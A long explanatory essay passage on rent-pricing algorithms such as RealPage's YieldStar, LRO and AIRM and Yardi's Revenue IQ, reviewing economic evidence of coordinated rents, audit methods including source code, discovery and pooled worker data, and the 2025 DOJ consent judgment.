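The researchers first used rents, occupancy and census records of which households live in which kinds of apartments to estimate how renters weigh rent against size, age and quality. From these estimates, they calculated how many tenants each building would lose if it raised its rent, and which other buildings would gain them. Popular buildings tend to be expensive, which can make renters look as if they don't mind high rents. To avoid this error, the researchers used differences in rent that come from how many similar buildings compete nearby.

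Next they calculated the most profitable markup under each description. The markup is the gap between the rent and the landlord's cost of housing one more tenant, and it is higher under joint pricing. They then subtracted each markup from the actual rent to get two estimates of that cost.

Researchers can't observe these costs, but they can ask which estimates are believable. In this invented example, two identical buildings differ only in how many of their competitors use the same program:

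| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors with the same program | Few | Many |
| Actual rent | $1,780 | $1,830 |
| Markup if each owner prices alone | $550 | $550 |
| Implied cost | $1,230 | $1,280 |
| Markup if users price jointly | $560 | $610 |
| Implied cost | $1,220 | $1,220 |

If the owners set rents independently, Building B must cost $50 a month more per tenant to run than an identical building, just because its competitors use the same program. It makes much more sense that the owners set rents jointly and the two buildings cost the same to run.

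The test applies this reasoning to thousands of buildings. If a description of how buildings set rents is right, the cost it implies for each building should be unrelated to features of the competition that affect only that building's markup. A score above 1.96 favors joint pricing, a score below −1.96 favors independent pricing, and anything in between is inconclusive.

| Who might be pricing jointly | Years | Score |
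|---|---|---|
| YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| YieldStar and LRO users with each other | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |
| All RealPage customers after it bought LRO | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

(In their text, the researchers give slightly higher scores for the two programs' own users, 2.93 and 2.67.)

The test favors joint pricing among users of the same program but shows no clear sign of it between users of different programs. The result within each program holds when the researchers treat all buildings under one management company as a single firm, so common management is less likely to explain it.

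RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 offered another chance to look for coordination. In some markets, YieldStar and LRO had equal shares, so the purchase put many more apartments under one vendor. In others, one program already dominated and little changed. Calder-Wang and Kim compared the two kinds of market and found no significant difference in rents or occupancy in the following year. This could be because the two programs kept separate databases, as RealPage says they did, or because the software had never coordinated rents.

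### What the test can't settle

A conduct test shows which of two descriptions fits the data better, but both may be wrong. For example, Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that software that underestimates how easily tenants leave could also raise rents above the competitive level.

The test doesn't show how closely users coordinated, either, because for each program it also favors partial coordination over independent pricing, even when each owner gives fellow users' profits only a tenth of the weight it gives its own.

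The model is static, so its owners don't consider how today's rent affects what they can earn later. It therefore leaves out landlords who keep an apartment empty for a few weeks in the hope of a better tenant. The researchers argue that waiting matters less for apartments than for airline seats, because a day's vacancy is a small part of a year's lease. They warn against using the test where timing matters more.

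They also left out New York, because many of its supposedly market-rate apartments have regulated rents, and several other cities for which they lacked reliable property tax rates.

### $25, $53 or $70 a month

Three estimates have circulated of how much coordination costs the average tenant in a building that uses the software. Two came from the same researchers in the same month.

| Monthly cost | Source | Who coordinates | Rents from | Cost per year |
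|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | Calder-Wang and Kim, paper | YieldStar users with each other, and LRO users with each other | 2019 | $1.26 billion |
| $53 | Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | All users of both programs | 2019 | $2.7 billion |
| $70 | Council of Economic Advisers | Users of each program, separately | 2023 | $3.8 billion |

The $25 is the average gap between joint and independent markups in the ten cities, or about 1.4 percent of the rent. In 2009, when fewer landlords had the software, the gap was about $14. It varies widely by place, with the middle half of the 2019 estimates running from $9 to $37.

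The researchers multiply $24.90 by the 4.2 million American apartments that use the software and get about $105 million a month. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, but the paper gives $1.5 billion because of an arithmetic error.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination would cost $53 if all of RealPage's customers priced as one firm after RealPage bought LRO. Their test of whether customers did so was inconclusive, so the evidence for the $25 estimate is better. They presented the $53 as their main result at a Federal Trade Commission conference on February 24, 2026, six days after the date on the paper, and their slides don't mention the assumption behind it.

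The Council of Economic Advisers' $70 estimate, which assumes coordination, is about 4 percent of rent. That implies an average rent close to the one in the ten cities Calder-Wang and Kim studied, so higher rents in 2023 don't explain why the Council's estimate is nearly three times theirs.

The difference seems to come mainly from the estimates of where departing tenants go. Coordination is worth more to a landlord if these tenants tend to move to another building with the same software. The elasticities that the Council took from an earlier version of the paper imply that about 60 of every 100 tenants who leave a building over its rent move to another building in the Moody's data. In the 2026 version, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate directly that only 21 do. Their new elasticities still imply about 60, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Using 21 in the Council's method would lower its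 figure to roughly $25.

The researchers and the Council of Economic Advisers both call their totals lower bounds, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do. The totals are lower bounds if the software's users coordinated fully, as all three figures assume. If they coordinated only partly, the cost to their own tenants would be less than $25.

### Shared information without collusion

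Rents could also change because landlords who pool data know more about the market, even if each still sets rents alone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion.

Nobody outside RealPage knows exactly what each landlord learned from the software, so the researchers consider every possibility. They work out which costs would make the observed rents a sensible choice for a landlord acting alone. If all of those costs are absurd, better information can't explain the rents. The landlords must have had some other reason not to undercut each other, such as the fear that rivals would punish them.

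Considering every possibility could make almost any rent look reasonable, so the analysis assumes, roughly, that landlords' estimates vary no more than the thing they are estimating. If demand swings between 80 and 120 renters, a landlord with imperfect information might expect anywhere from 90 to 110, but not 60 or 140.

The abstract of the preliminary draft, dated January 16, 2026, describes this method but gives no result. It calls the effect of sharper information an economic "gray zone", so even a clear result might not settle whether the data sharing was acceptable.

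### Do minority neighborhoods pay more?

*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) examines rents in ten metropolitan areas from 2019 to 2023. Its main finding is that large corporate landlords are associated with faster rent growth in census tracts where most residents are Black or Hispanic, but not in other tracts of the same city.

The study's design can't answer this important question. It measures the share of rented homes that belong to five large real estate companies, not the share that landlords price with software. All five had adopted pricing software by 2008, according to Calder-Wang and Kim, but the study counts an apartment that Greystar manages for another owner as having no algorithmic landlord. The study also can't show what happens when a landlord adopts the software, since the five had used it for over a decade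 by 2019.

Only 44 of the 583 tracts with rent data had a Black and Hispanic majority. The difference is no longer statistically significant if the cutoff for such a tract rises from 50 to 60 percent, though it is significant when Ranade uses the minority share itself instead of a cutoff. Across all tracts, more corporate ownership is associated with faster rent growth when the study compares different cities, but with slower growth within cities.

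The headline numbers are also too large. Ranade reports that doubling corporate ownership is associated with 2.8 percentage points more rent growth over the four years. But the regression uses the natural logarithm of one plus the ownership share, which rises by much less than one when the share doubles. In the median tract, where the five companies own about 22 percent of the rented homes, doubling their share corresponds to about 0.5 percentage points more rent growth.

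The reported 5.9-point gap between minority and white tracts has the same problem, and shrinks to about 1 point when corrected. A 5.9-point difference would require the companies to go from owning none of the rented homes in a tract to owning 172 percent of them.

A machine learning model that Ranade describes as independent confirmation uses the same tracts and the same variables, so it adds little.

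Direct overcharges probably fall mostly on renters who are better off than average. In the ten cities Calder-Wang and Kim studied, households in the kinds of buildings they covered earned about 30 percent more than the average renter. Poorer renters may still pay more if other landlords raise their rents in response.

### Skeptics and later evidence

To say that software raised rents by $25, a study has to estimate what rents would have been without the software. Every study here faces this difficulty, which Ned Resnikoff's 2026 commentary on RealPage states in its title, *Every Causal Claim is a Counterfactual*.

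Even a monopolist cuts prices when demand falls, so measuring the software's effect requires comparing actual rents with what they would have been without it. Skeptics, too, often skip this comparison. The Property Chronicle notes that rents in Seattle, where RealPage's software is especially common, have sometimes fallen and often lagged behind inflation. It argues that collusive rents wouldn't drop so fast, though it acknowledges that this isn't a definitive study. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2009 Seattle's rents fell further than they would have without the software, because responsive pricing outweighed a small amount of coordination. They estimate that by 2019 both were pushing the city's rents up.

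Some people in the industry reject the accusation entirely. The Real Deal's *Experts call claims of RealPage landlord cartel “bogus”* (2023) describes a 2023 report by a group that included two people quoted in ProPublica's investigation. The group argued that the software could not have raised rents illegally. Their evidence needs careful checking because of their jobs. So far, the better evidence of a benefit to renters comes from the same academics who found signs of coordination.

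A milder objection is that software can't be the main reason housing is expensive. Mason (2026), in *Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution*, blames a shortage of homes. The Council of Economic Advisers also names undersupply as the root cause, and an overcharge of 1 to 4 percent fits that view. The overcharge could still be worth preventing, since building enough homes takes many years and $25 a month is $300 a year.

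Less is known about the years after ProPublica's 2022 investigation. Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*, collected rents from the web and compared similar buildings with and without RealPage's software. According to Ranade, a 2024 project with the same lead author found that the software's users charged significantly more. Matching buildings can account for age and size, but perhaps not for a renovated kitchen or a better view. It also can't show whether higher rents come from coordination or from landlords raising rents that had been too low.

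None of these studies compares rents before and after landlords lost access to competitors' nonpublic data. That comparison would be a more direct test, especially if it included similar buildings elsewhere whose landlords kept access. It could still mislead, because landlords may have become more cautious as soon as renters began suing in late 2022, well before any rule changed.

### Who lost, and how much

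If the $25 estimate is right, most of it is a transfer from tenants to owners. Tenants who stay pay $300 more a year. Counting only occupied apartments, which average about 95 percent of the total in the ten cities, the transfer comes to about $1.2 billion a year.

Neither Calder-Wang and Kim nor the Council of Economic Advisers estimates how many homes coordination leaves empty. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides show the loss as a shaded area in a diagram, but their other results allow a rough guess at its size. From 2016 to 2018, occupancy in buildings that used the software was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in similar buildings. Across 4.2 million apartments, that would be 21,000 to 30,000 extra vacancies.

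If each of those apartments were worth $1,800 a month to the household that would have lived there and cost the landlord $400 a month to service, the loss would be about $350 million to $500 million a year. The loss is smaller if displaced households moved into homes that would otherwise have stood empty. The vacancies also reflect all of the software's effects, not only coordination.

Some of those other effects may be good for society. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that from 2009 to 2011, landlords without the software set markups about 49 percent above the most profitable level. Software that corrected this would have helped both landlords and tenants. From 2016 to 2019, the markups of landlords without the software were about 29 percent below that level, so software would have raised rents even without coordination.

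In the researchers' model, higher rents in a boom also increase welfare, because the cost of housing another tenant rises steeply as a building fills up. That assumption about costs is reasonable if a nearly full building has no time to repair apartments between tenants. If the next tenant adds only a few hundred dollars a month in water and wear, an apartment left empty during a boom is more likely to be wasted.

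Renters in other buildings may have lost money too. About 36 million rental homes in American metropolitan areas don't use RealPage's programs. If coordination elsewhere raised their rents by an average of $1 a month, those tenants would pay about $435 million more a year. The Council of Economic Advisers expects the total effect to be large but didn't estimate it.

In Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model, a household that leaves one apartment always rents another in the same part of the city. The model leaves out families that move in with relatives or leave the city because they can't afford the rent, so it can't be used to estimate how many people go without a home of their own.

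## Which audits brought the trade-offs to light

Calder-Wang and Kim compared more than 37,000 buildings without seeing the programs that priced them. Others got more direct evidence about such software by complaining to the vendor, reading its executives' public remarks, obtaining its internal messages through the courts, or inspecting source code. Few of them called this an audit, but all were checking what a pricing program did, and each could see only part of it.

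### Landlords and renters

Landlords, the first to know when apartments stayed empty, could also see the recommended rents and the list of peers. Two of them noticed that AIRM was recommending high rents while they were short of tenants. The earlier complaint came in May 2022, a little over two years after AIRM's launch. Neither landlord needed the code to notice the problem, but they couldn't tell on their own whether a rule, a bad forecast or a weak market was to blame.

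A single building produces too little evidence to settle that. In the winter example, a rent of $1,400 would attract six new tenants on average. If renters decide independently, the building would still get four or fewer about 29 percent of the time by chance. A landlord who signs four leases at some other rent therefore can't conclude much from that number. RealPage could have compared thousands of similar floor plans.

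Landlords also had little reason to object to a feature that made them money. According to the Department of Justice, one told RealPage that they had always liked another of its products because the algorithm used other subscribers' proprietary data, and added, "That's classic price fixing." The landlord seems to have meant this as praise, but the same concern was central to the later lawsuits.

Renters had even less information. Days into the first pandemic lockdowns, Kaylee Hutchinson's landlord in Boston told her that her rent was going up, although people were leaving the city. The staff insisted that the market rate was 6.5 percent above what she was paying. A few weeks later, she moved into a vacant apartment in the same building that was advertised for less. She had noticed the price difference herself, but she didn't know that the landlord was a RealPage client until ProPublica investigated.

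### Executives' own words

ProPublica published *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why* in October 2022, twenty years after RealPage bought YieldStar. Its reporters had no access to the source code and no power to demand documents. They used promotional videos, investor calls, trade magazines and property data, and interviewed former employees and two of the software's designers.

Much of the best evidence had been public for years. In 2017, RealPage's chief executive, Steve Winn, told investors about a landlord that earned more by filling fewer apartments, an idea he said was at first "very hard for executives to accept."

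Winn's figures imply that the landlord collected about 5 to 7 percent more from each occupied apartment, since revenue rose 3 to 4 percent while occupancy fell from 97 or 98 percent to 95 percent. Winn didn't say how much rents had risen at similar buildings over the same period, so the software may account for only part of the increase. But the remark shows that RealPage knew its program could raise revenue by leaving homes empty and presented this to investors as a success.

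ProPublica also found that in one Seattle ZIP code, the ten largest management companies ran 70 percent of the 9,066 market-rate apartments in buildings with five or more units. All ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings, so the software could have priced well under 70 percent of the apartments.

The reporters then compared two buildings about six blocks apart. At Fountain Court, whose owner had told investors in 2008 that it was adopting YieldStar, rents had risen 42 percent since 2012, compared with 33 percent at similar downtown buildings. At the Humphrey, a 1923 building whose manager didn't use such software, rents had barely moved in recent years. Two buildings are too few to show what caused the difference. The Humphrey's manager preferred to keep turnover low and might have done so with any software. The 33 percent average is also a poor benchmark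 because it probably includes other buildings with RealPage's software.

RealPage replied that it used market data "in a legally compliant manner" and that its software helped keep rents from becoming unaffordable.

The article didn't describe the hard floor, revenue protection or the governor. Executives talk to investors about revenue and have no reason to mention a rule that blocks rent cuts. The article's main effect was to prompt people with more legal power to investigate. ProPublica later reported that dozens of tenants sued after it appeared. Four years after the article, a court approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million, according to Strupp.

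### Messages and testimony

Lawyers in an American court case can use a process called discovery to force a company to hand over internal documents and make its employees testify. Government investigators have similar powers before they sue. Years before Jeffrey Roper helped develop YieldStar, federal agents removed a computer and documents from his office at Alaska Airlines.

The Department of Justice learned about the guardrails from this kind of evidence, and it is hard to see how an outsider could have inferred them. Suppose a researcher sees the invented floor plan in winter, with a rent of $1,500 and two empty apartments. The program may have calculated that $1,500 earns the most once every tenant pays the new rent, or it may have calculated $1,400 and been stopped by the hard floor. The manager may have rejected a cut, or the forecast may have been wrong. The researcher would see the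 same rent and vacancies in every case. A RealPage data scientist's message that revenue protection was blocking a rent cut rules out most of these explanations.

Internal documents can also reveal what the people running a program hoped it would do. According to the Department of Justice, the vice president who spoke of the "greater good" said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other." A statistical test can show that rents look coordinated, but not that anyone at the vendor expected or wanted this.

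The government published this evidence in its amended complaint in January 2025, almost five years after AIRM's launch and more than two decades after YieldStar's.

Discovery depends on what people happened to write down. Revenue protection came up in messages because two landlords complained and someone had to answer them. A rule that added $10 to every rent without drawing complaints might never have been mentioned. Measuring how much each guardrail added to rents would require the program's nightly records, not a selection of emails.

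### Yardi's source code

Yardi Systems, a California company that competes with RealPage, sells a rent-pricing program called Revenue IQ, formerly RENTmaximizer. In February 2024, renters sued Yardi and several landlords in a California court. In their complaint, they alleged a "give to get" deal in which landlords gave Yardi their confidential rents and received recommendations based on other landlords' rents.

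Yardi says it asked the court for a chance to disprove the renters' allegations about its software (Yardi, 2025). The two sides agreed to first examine only whether the software used one customer's pricing data to calculate recommendations for another. Yardi then gave the renters its source code. Judge Michael Markman's order of October 6, 2025 describes three kinds of data that the program could use.

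| Data | Source | Use in Revenue IQ |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord's own rents and leases | The landlord | Pricing that landlord's apartments only |
| Competitors' rents | Yardi's databases, which its callers help to fill | Comparison with three to five buildings that the landlord usually chooses |
| Nationwide coefficients | Aggregated data in Yardi's system | Predicting how many of a building's apartments will be available in 30 days |

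The callers posed as prospective tenants when they phoned landlords, and Yardi told them not to say whom they worked for. The renters pointed out that rents collected this way could affect both the comparisons and the 30-day prediction. Markman agreed that such information could be both public and commercially sensitive, but he reasoned that a company that has to trick landlords into revealing their rents has no agreement with them to share those rents.

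The renters then argued that the program's data didn't matter, because the landlords had accepted an invitation to adopt the same algorithm and beat the market. Markman rejected this too. He found no evidence of an agreement among the landlords, only separate software licenses, and he drew on a 2025 federal appeals ruling about Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing program. Yardi and the landlords won without a trial. His ruling was the first on algorithmic price fixing at that stage of a case, according to Inside Class Actions (2025).

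Inspecting the code favored the vendor in this case, and it answered the question the two sides had chosen much more firmly than emails or statistics could. Markman called Yardi's decision to produce the code "critical." The case also moved fairly quickly, with a ruling 20 months after the lawsuit was filed.

The ruling addressed a narrow question, however. The court didn't have to determine whether Revenue IQ leaves apartments empty to raise revenue, or whether it limits rent cuts more than increases, so the ruling doesn't establish what the program does to rents or occupancy. Yardi called the ruling a "sweeping vindication" of its product, which is fair for the accusation that it passed clients' confidential rents to their competitors. But two programs that share no data can also settle on rents that are too high if each ignores what the other charges.

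A similar case in federal court in Washington State has gone differently. Renters filed it in September 2023, and Judge Robert Lasnik let it proceed in December 2024. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), he found that the renters had adequately alleged that landlords understood that giving Yardi their data would benefit them only if competitors did the same. At that stage, he had to assume that the renters' allegations were true.

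Yardi then offered the federal court its source code as well, according to *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit* (Dixon, 2025). *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the renters responded by asking how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents, information the code can't contain.

Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reported that in October 2026 the judge largely refused to end the case and allowed the renters to seek evidence from the landlords. The ruling means only that the court wants more facts before it decides. Yardi told Multifamily Dive that the allegations are "simply false."

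The renters' request makes sense given what the government found at RealPage. Someone reading the code of AIRM, RealPage's pricing software, would have found the governor and could have determined how many days it averages, but would have learned nothing about how RealPage's advisors pressed managers to accept the software's prices.

Auditors learn the most by running the code on real inputs, as Hortaçsu and colleagues did with an airline's revenue management software. No court has published anything comparable on such software for apartments.

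### Rents and occupancy from outside

Researchers without access to a program can still measure its average effect across thousands of buildings, which a landlord or a lawyer reading internal emails can't do. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with the software cut rents further than others in the recession. That finding doesn't appear in the government's complaint, and nobody could have learned it by reading about the guardrails. Their estimate of $25 a month also shows the size of the effect, which the internal messages don't.

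But statistics can't be used to identify which part of the software is responsible. A hard floor, a shared estimate of demand and a vendor's pressure on managers would each need a different repair, yet any of them could produce slightly higher rents and slightly lower occupancy where many neighbors use the same program.

Daily rents for each floor plan could narrow this down. The governor delays cuts but not increases, so these rents should rise in sudden jumps and fall late. Surveys that record a building's average asking rent are too coarse to show a three-day delay. The hard floor is even more difficult to detect from outside, because it depends on a private list of peers and on rents that only RealPage could see.

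This method was also slow. The current version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper came out more than two decades after landlords began using the software.

### Shoppers comparing prices at the same moment

Auditors can check grocery prices more directly, because many people can look up the same box of cereal at once. In 2022 the delivery company Instacart bought Eversight, whose software tests different prices on different shoppers to measure how sensitive they are to price. Instacart says the software can raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent.

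Three years later, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups recruited volunteers to look for these tests. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five sessions in September 2025, covering three Safeway and two Target stores. In four sessions, volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. The fifth produced much the same results with participants sitting together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., so that differences in location couldn't explain differences in price.

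Although 437 people took part, the researchers could use only 193 submissions because many others had the wrong item, the wrong store or missing screenshots. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. One Safeway sold the same dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The price of a whole basket differed by about 7 percent.

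Groundwork Collaborative multiplies that 7 percent by $17,424, Instacart's estimate of a family's yearly grocery bill, to get a possible cost of about $1,200 a year. This is the difference between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, most shoppers saw one of the lowest totals, and the average was only about 2 percent above the cheapest basket, which would be closer to $340 a year. At a Safeway in Seattle, though, 92 percent of shoppers saw more than the lowest total.

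Neither comparison shows what shoppers lost, because nobody knows what Instacart would have charged everyone without the tests. Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price. If so, the standard price of a box of crackers in Seattle was probably $4.89, the highest of the four prices, since 62 percent of shoppers saw it. The other shoppers would then have received a discount.

The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices, and found no meaningful differences. This fits the company's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data. But the study had 193 people spread over five sessions, so it could have missed a small effect, and the volunteers weren't representative of American shoppers.

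When asked for comment, Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. So for some of the groceries, Instacart both ran the tests and set the price, which the screenshots couldn't show.

The report came out on December 9, 2025, and Instacart ended the price tests on December 22. The company said the tests "missed the mark for some customers," according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart still lets stores and brands test promotions and discounts. The volunteers had also found that everyone paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

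Fortune (2025) reported that the program was meant to help stores learn what customers would pay. Random price tests are the most reliable way to do this, and they avoid the errors that come from studying only past sales. The volunteers could show that the tests were happening, but not whether Instacart's clients later used the results to raise or cut prices.

The same method would reveal little about AIRM. Ten volunteers asking about the same apartment on the same day would probably hear the same rent, and none of them would find out how many apartments were empty or why.

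### Drivers' own records

Uber drivers in Britain obtained data that the company doesn't show in its app by using British and European data protection rules, which let people demand a copy of the information a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers, at the University of Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that files such requests for gig workers.

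Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25 percent. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing" in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, and drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid.

In the drivers' records, Uber's mean share per trip was still 25 percent, which partly supports its statement to the press that its share "remained stable for many years." But the median rose to 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

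Uber can earn more from the same fares even if its average share per trip stays the same. Suppose two trips have fares of £10 and £40. If Uber keeps 25 percent of each, it earns £12.50. If it instead keeps 10 percent of the cheap trip and 40 percent of the expensive one, its average share is still 25 percent, but it earns £17. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, with Uber keeping a larger share of higher fares. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving with a passenger, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. Binns and colleagues don't report adjusting these two amounts for inflation, so general price rises may explain part of the increase.

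| Measure | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only pickups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay of 114 drivers who worked throughout, including waiting | £18.52 | £17.07 |

(The first two rows are adjusted for inflation. All figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.)

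Drivers' pay fell much more if waiting counts as work. Uber doesn't pay drivers to wait, so it has little reason to limit their waiting time. Like a tenant's surplus, that time falls outside the company's measure of success. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

The researchers also tested whether drivers could still rely on experience. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The model scored 0.84 for 2022 and −54 for 2023. The score rose to 0.89 for 2024, so the new pattern could be learned, but only from trips made after the change.

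The 258 drivers are a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 in Britain, and people who ask for their data may already be unhappy with Uber. The records lacked usable fares for the year before dynamic pricing began, so the comparison of Uber's share relies on earlier years. Changes in the number of drivers or passengers could explain some of the fall in pay, and the researchers don't claim that dynamic pricing caused it. The records also don't show whether passengers got anything in return, such as shorter waits.

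The study appeared in June 2025, a little over two years after the change. The American project *FairFare* (2025) pooled the records of 45 drivers and 76,625 rides and found that fees took about 30 percent of what customers paid. Tenants could pool their leases in the same way to learn who pays more for a similar apartment, but leases don't record the recommended rent or the homes that nobody leased.

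### Which methods find which problems

A pricing program can go wrong because the client's interests differ from society's, because the program optimizes for something other than what the client wants, or because its model of the market is wrong. None of the audit methods works well for all three problems.

| Method | Client's interests against society's | Program's goal against the client's | Model against the world |
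|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords' complaints | Rarely, since landlords may gain | Can reveal symptoms | Can reveal symptoms |
| Executives' public statements | Yes, when they boast about it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Internal messages and testimony | Yes, but not its size | Yes | In single cases, such as peers 100 miles away |
| Source code | Only when run on real data | Yes, if someone asks the right question | Only when run on real data |
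| Statistics on many buildings | Yes, on average | No | Partly, but hard to tell from coordination |
| Shoppers comparing prices | Only differences between customers | No | No |
| Workers' pooled records | Yes, for the workers | No | No |

Uber both writes and uses the program, so there is no separate client whose goal the program could fail to serve.

### Checks that could have come sooner

RealPage and its clients already had the data to find most of these problems within weeks.

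RealPage could have checked whether the guardrails served landlords by saving the rent the optimizer first calculated each night alongside the rent it finally recommended. In the earlier eight-day example, the governor that averages past calculations changes four recommendations and raises all of them, by $35 on average. An engineer could hardly have missed a report showing that a rule had changed thousands of rents and never lowered one. Landlords could have asked for the same report for their own buildings.

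Comparing forecasts with results wouldn't reveal whether more people would have rented at $1,400 than at $1,500. Someone has to try the lower rent.

One building is too small for this test, but a vendor could charge $1,400 for 25 similar floor plans and $1,500 for another 25. If the lower rent attracts six tenants instead of four, the two groups will sign about 150 and 100 leases, a difference too large to be luck. If it attracts no extra tenants, each landlord in the cheaper group loses $400 a month on four leases, or $4,800 over the year. The vendor could share that cost among all its clients, since all of them would benefit from the answer. Unlike Instacart's shoppers, everyone looking at the same apartment would see the same rent.

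The conflict between landlords and everyone else is the easiest to detect, but also the least likely to worry those who could detect it. A dashboard could show, next to each recommended rent increase, the predicted number of additional vacancies. For the hypothetical building of 100 apartments, it would show $1,000 more revenue a month and ten more vacancies. The landlord Winn described to investors chose the revenue, evidently after seeing numbers like these.

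## How courts and lawmakers changed the software

In November 2025, RealPage and the Department of Justice agreed to a consent judgment, a court order that puts a settlement into effect without a trial. RealPage pays no financial penalty, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). But it must follow rules about how its software calculates rents.

RealPage had already made some of the changes. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, praised the government's "willingness to bless the legality of RealPage's prior and planned product changes" in a company statement. It isn't clear how many of the changes the government had to force on the company.

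The Department of Justice explained the rules in a statement to the court.

| What the government alleged | What the judgment requires |
|---|---|
| The program used rivals' nonpublic data to calculate rents | With narrow exceptions, it may use only the owner's own data and public data |
| RealPage trained its models on rivals' recent leases | Nonpublic training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
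| Revenue protection lowered the target number of leases | RealPage may not artificially reduce target leases |
| Recommendations could go above the market range but not below it | They must be able to go equally far below and above, by a percentage the landlord sets |
| Sold-out mode recommended the highest rent among peers | The program may not use rivals' data while sold-out mode is on |
| RealPage pushed landlords to turn on auto-accept | Each user must be able to set its limits |
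| RealPage made it hard to reject a recommendation | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or impede overrides |

### Old data and borrowed data

The strictest data rule applies when the program calculates a rent for a particular building. RealPage has more freedom when it trains its models on past leases from many buildings, because the Department thinks old data pose less risk to competition.

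Under the 12-month rule, RealPage can't train on a 15-month lease until it ends. The Department treats lease data at least 16 months old as inactive, so RealPage could train on a two-year lease while the tenant still lives there. Only about 7 percent of leases run longer than a year.

RealPage is not allowed to train its models on rents, except for the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a particular renewal offer. Its current models can distinguish between states but not between cities, and any new model that uses nonpublic data must treat the whole country alike.

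RealPage's software can still use another owner's leasing history for a new building, but only if the new building's owner lacks two years of comparable records and the other building is in a different metropolitan area. It can't use the same history for competing owners in the same area. RealPage may also make limited use of answers from market surveys it conducted before September 30, 2024, but it can't conduct new ones for its pricing software.

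### The invented floor plan under the new rules

In the winter example, the landlord needed to charge $1,400 to attract six new tenants, but the hard floor kept the recommended rent at $1,500. Suppose the peers' public rents also run from $1,500 to $1,900, and the landlord lets the program go 10 percent beyond either end. The program can then recommend any rent from $1,350 to $2,090, including the $1,400 that would fill all 40 apartments.

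If the landlord chooses zero percent instead, the range is $1,500 to $1,900 and two apartments stay empty. The Department's explanation doesn't rule out that choice, and some landlords might make it. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) quotes one landlord describing its goal: "we will not be the reason any particular sub-market takes a rate dive."

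In its explanation, the Department doesn't mention the governor, the rule that delayed rent cuts but not increases. But it says any limit on increases and decreases must be symmetrical, which should rule out the governor in its old form. It doesn't say whether surcharges for leases ending in a crowded month must come with matching discounts for other months. RealPage can no longer use rivals' nonpublic lease dates to calculate those surcharges, but a program could still add them using the building's own lease dates.

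### Who checks the software

The government chooses a monitor, and RealPage pays for it. The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees and collect documents, and it reports to the government each year on whether RealPage is complying.

The government can also inspect the code and its pseudocode, a plain-language description of the program's steps. It can check the code against the whole judgment, whereas the renters in the California case against Yardi examined code to answer one agreed question. RealPage must explain on request how it trains the software and how the software sets prices, including any changes.

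RealPage's general counsel must certify every year that the company has complied with the data and software rules. Its pricing advisors must attest, under penalty of perjury, that they haven't shared rivals' nonpublic data.

A federal judge approved the judgment in May 2026, but reports differ on whether the approval was preliminary or final. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), dated May 18, calls it "preliminary" in the summary under that headline. A day later, Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported that the judge had signed off on the settlement. WSOC-TV described the approved document as a final judgment.

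"Preliminary" is probably a mistake, since preliminary approval is a step in class actions rather than in federal antitrust settlements. The Department of Justice's later proposed judgment for Willow Bridge, dated July 6, doesn't settle the exact date. It defines the RealPage judgment as one "entered" in the case, but another clause sets out what Willow Bridge may do after the RealPage judgment is entered.

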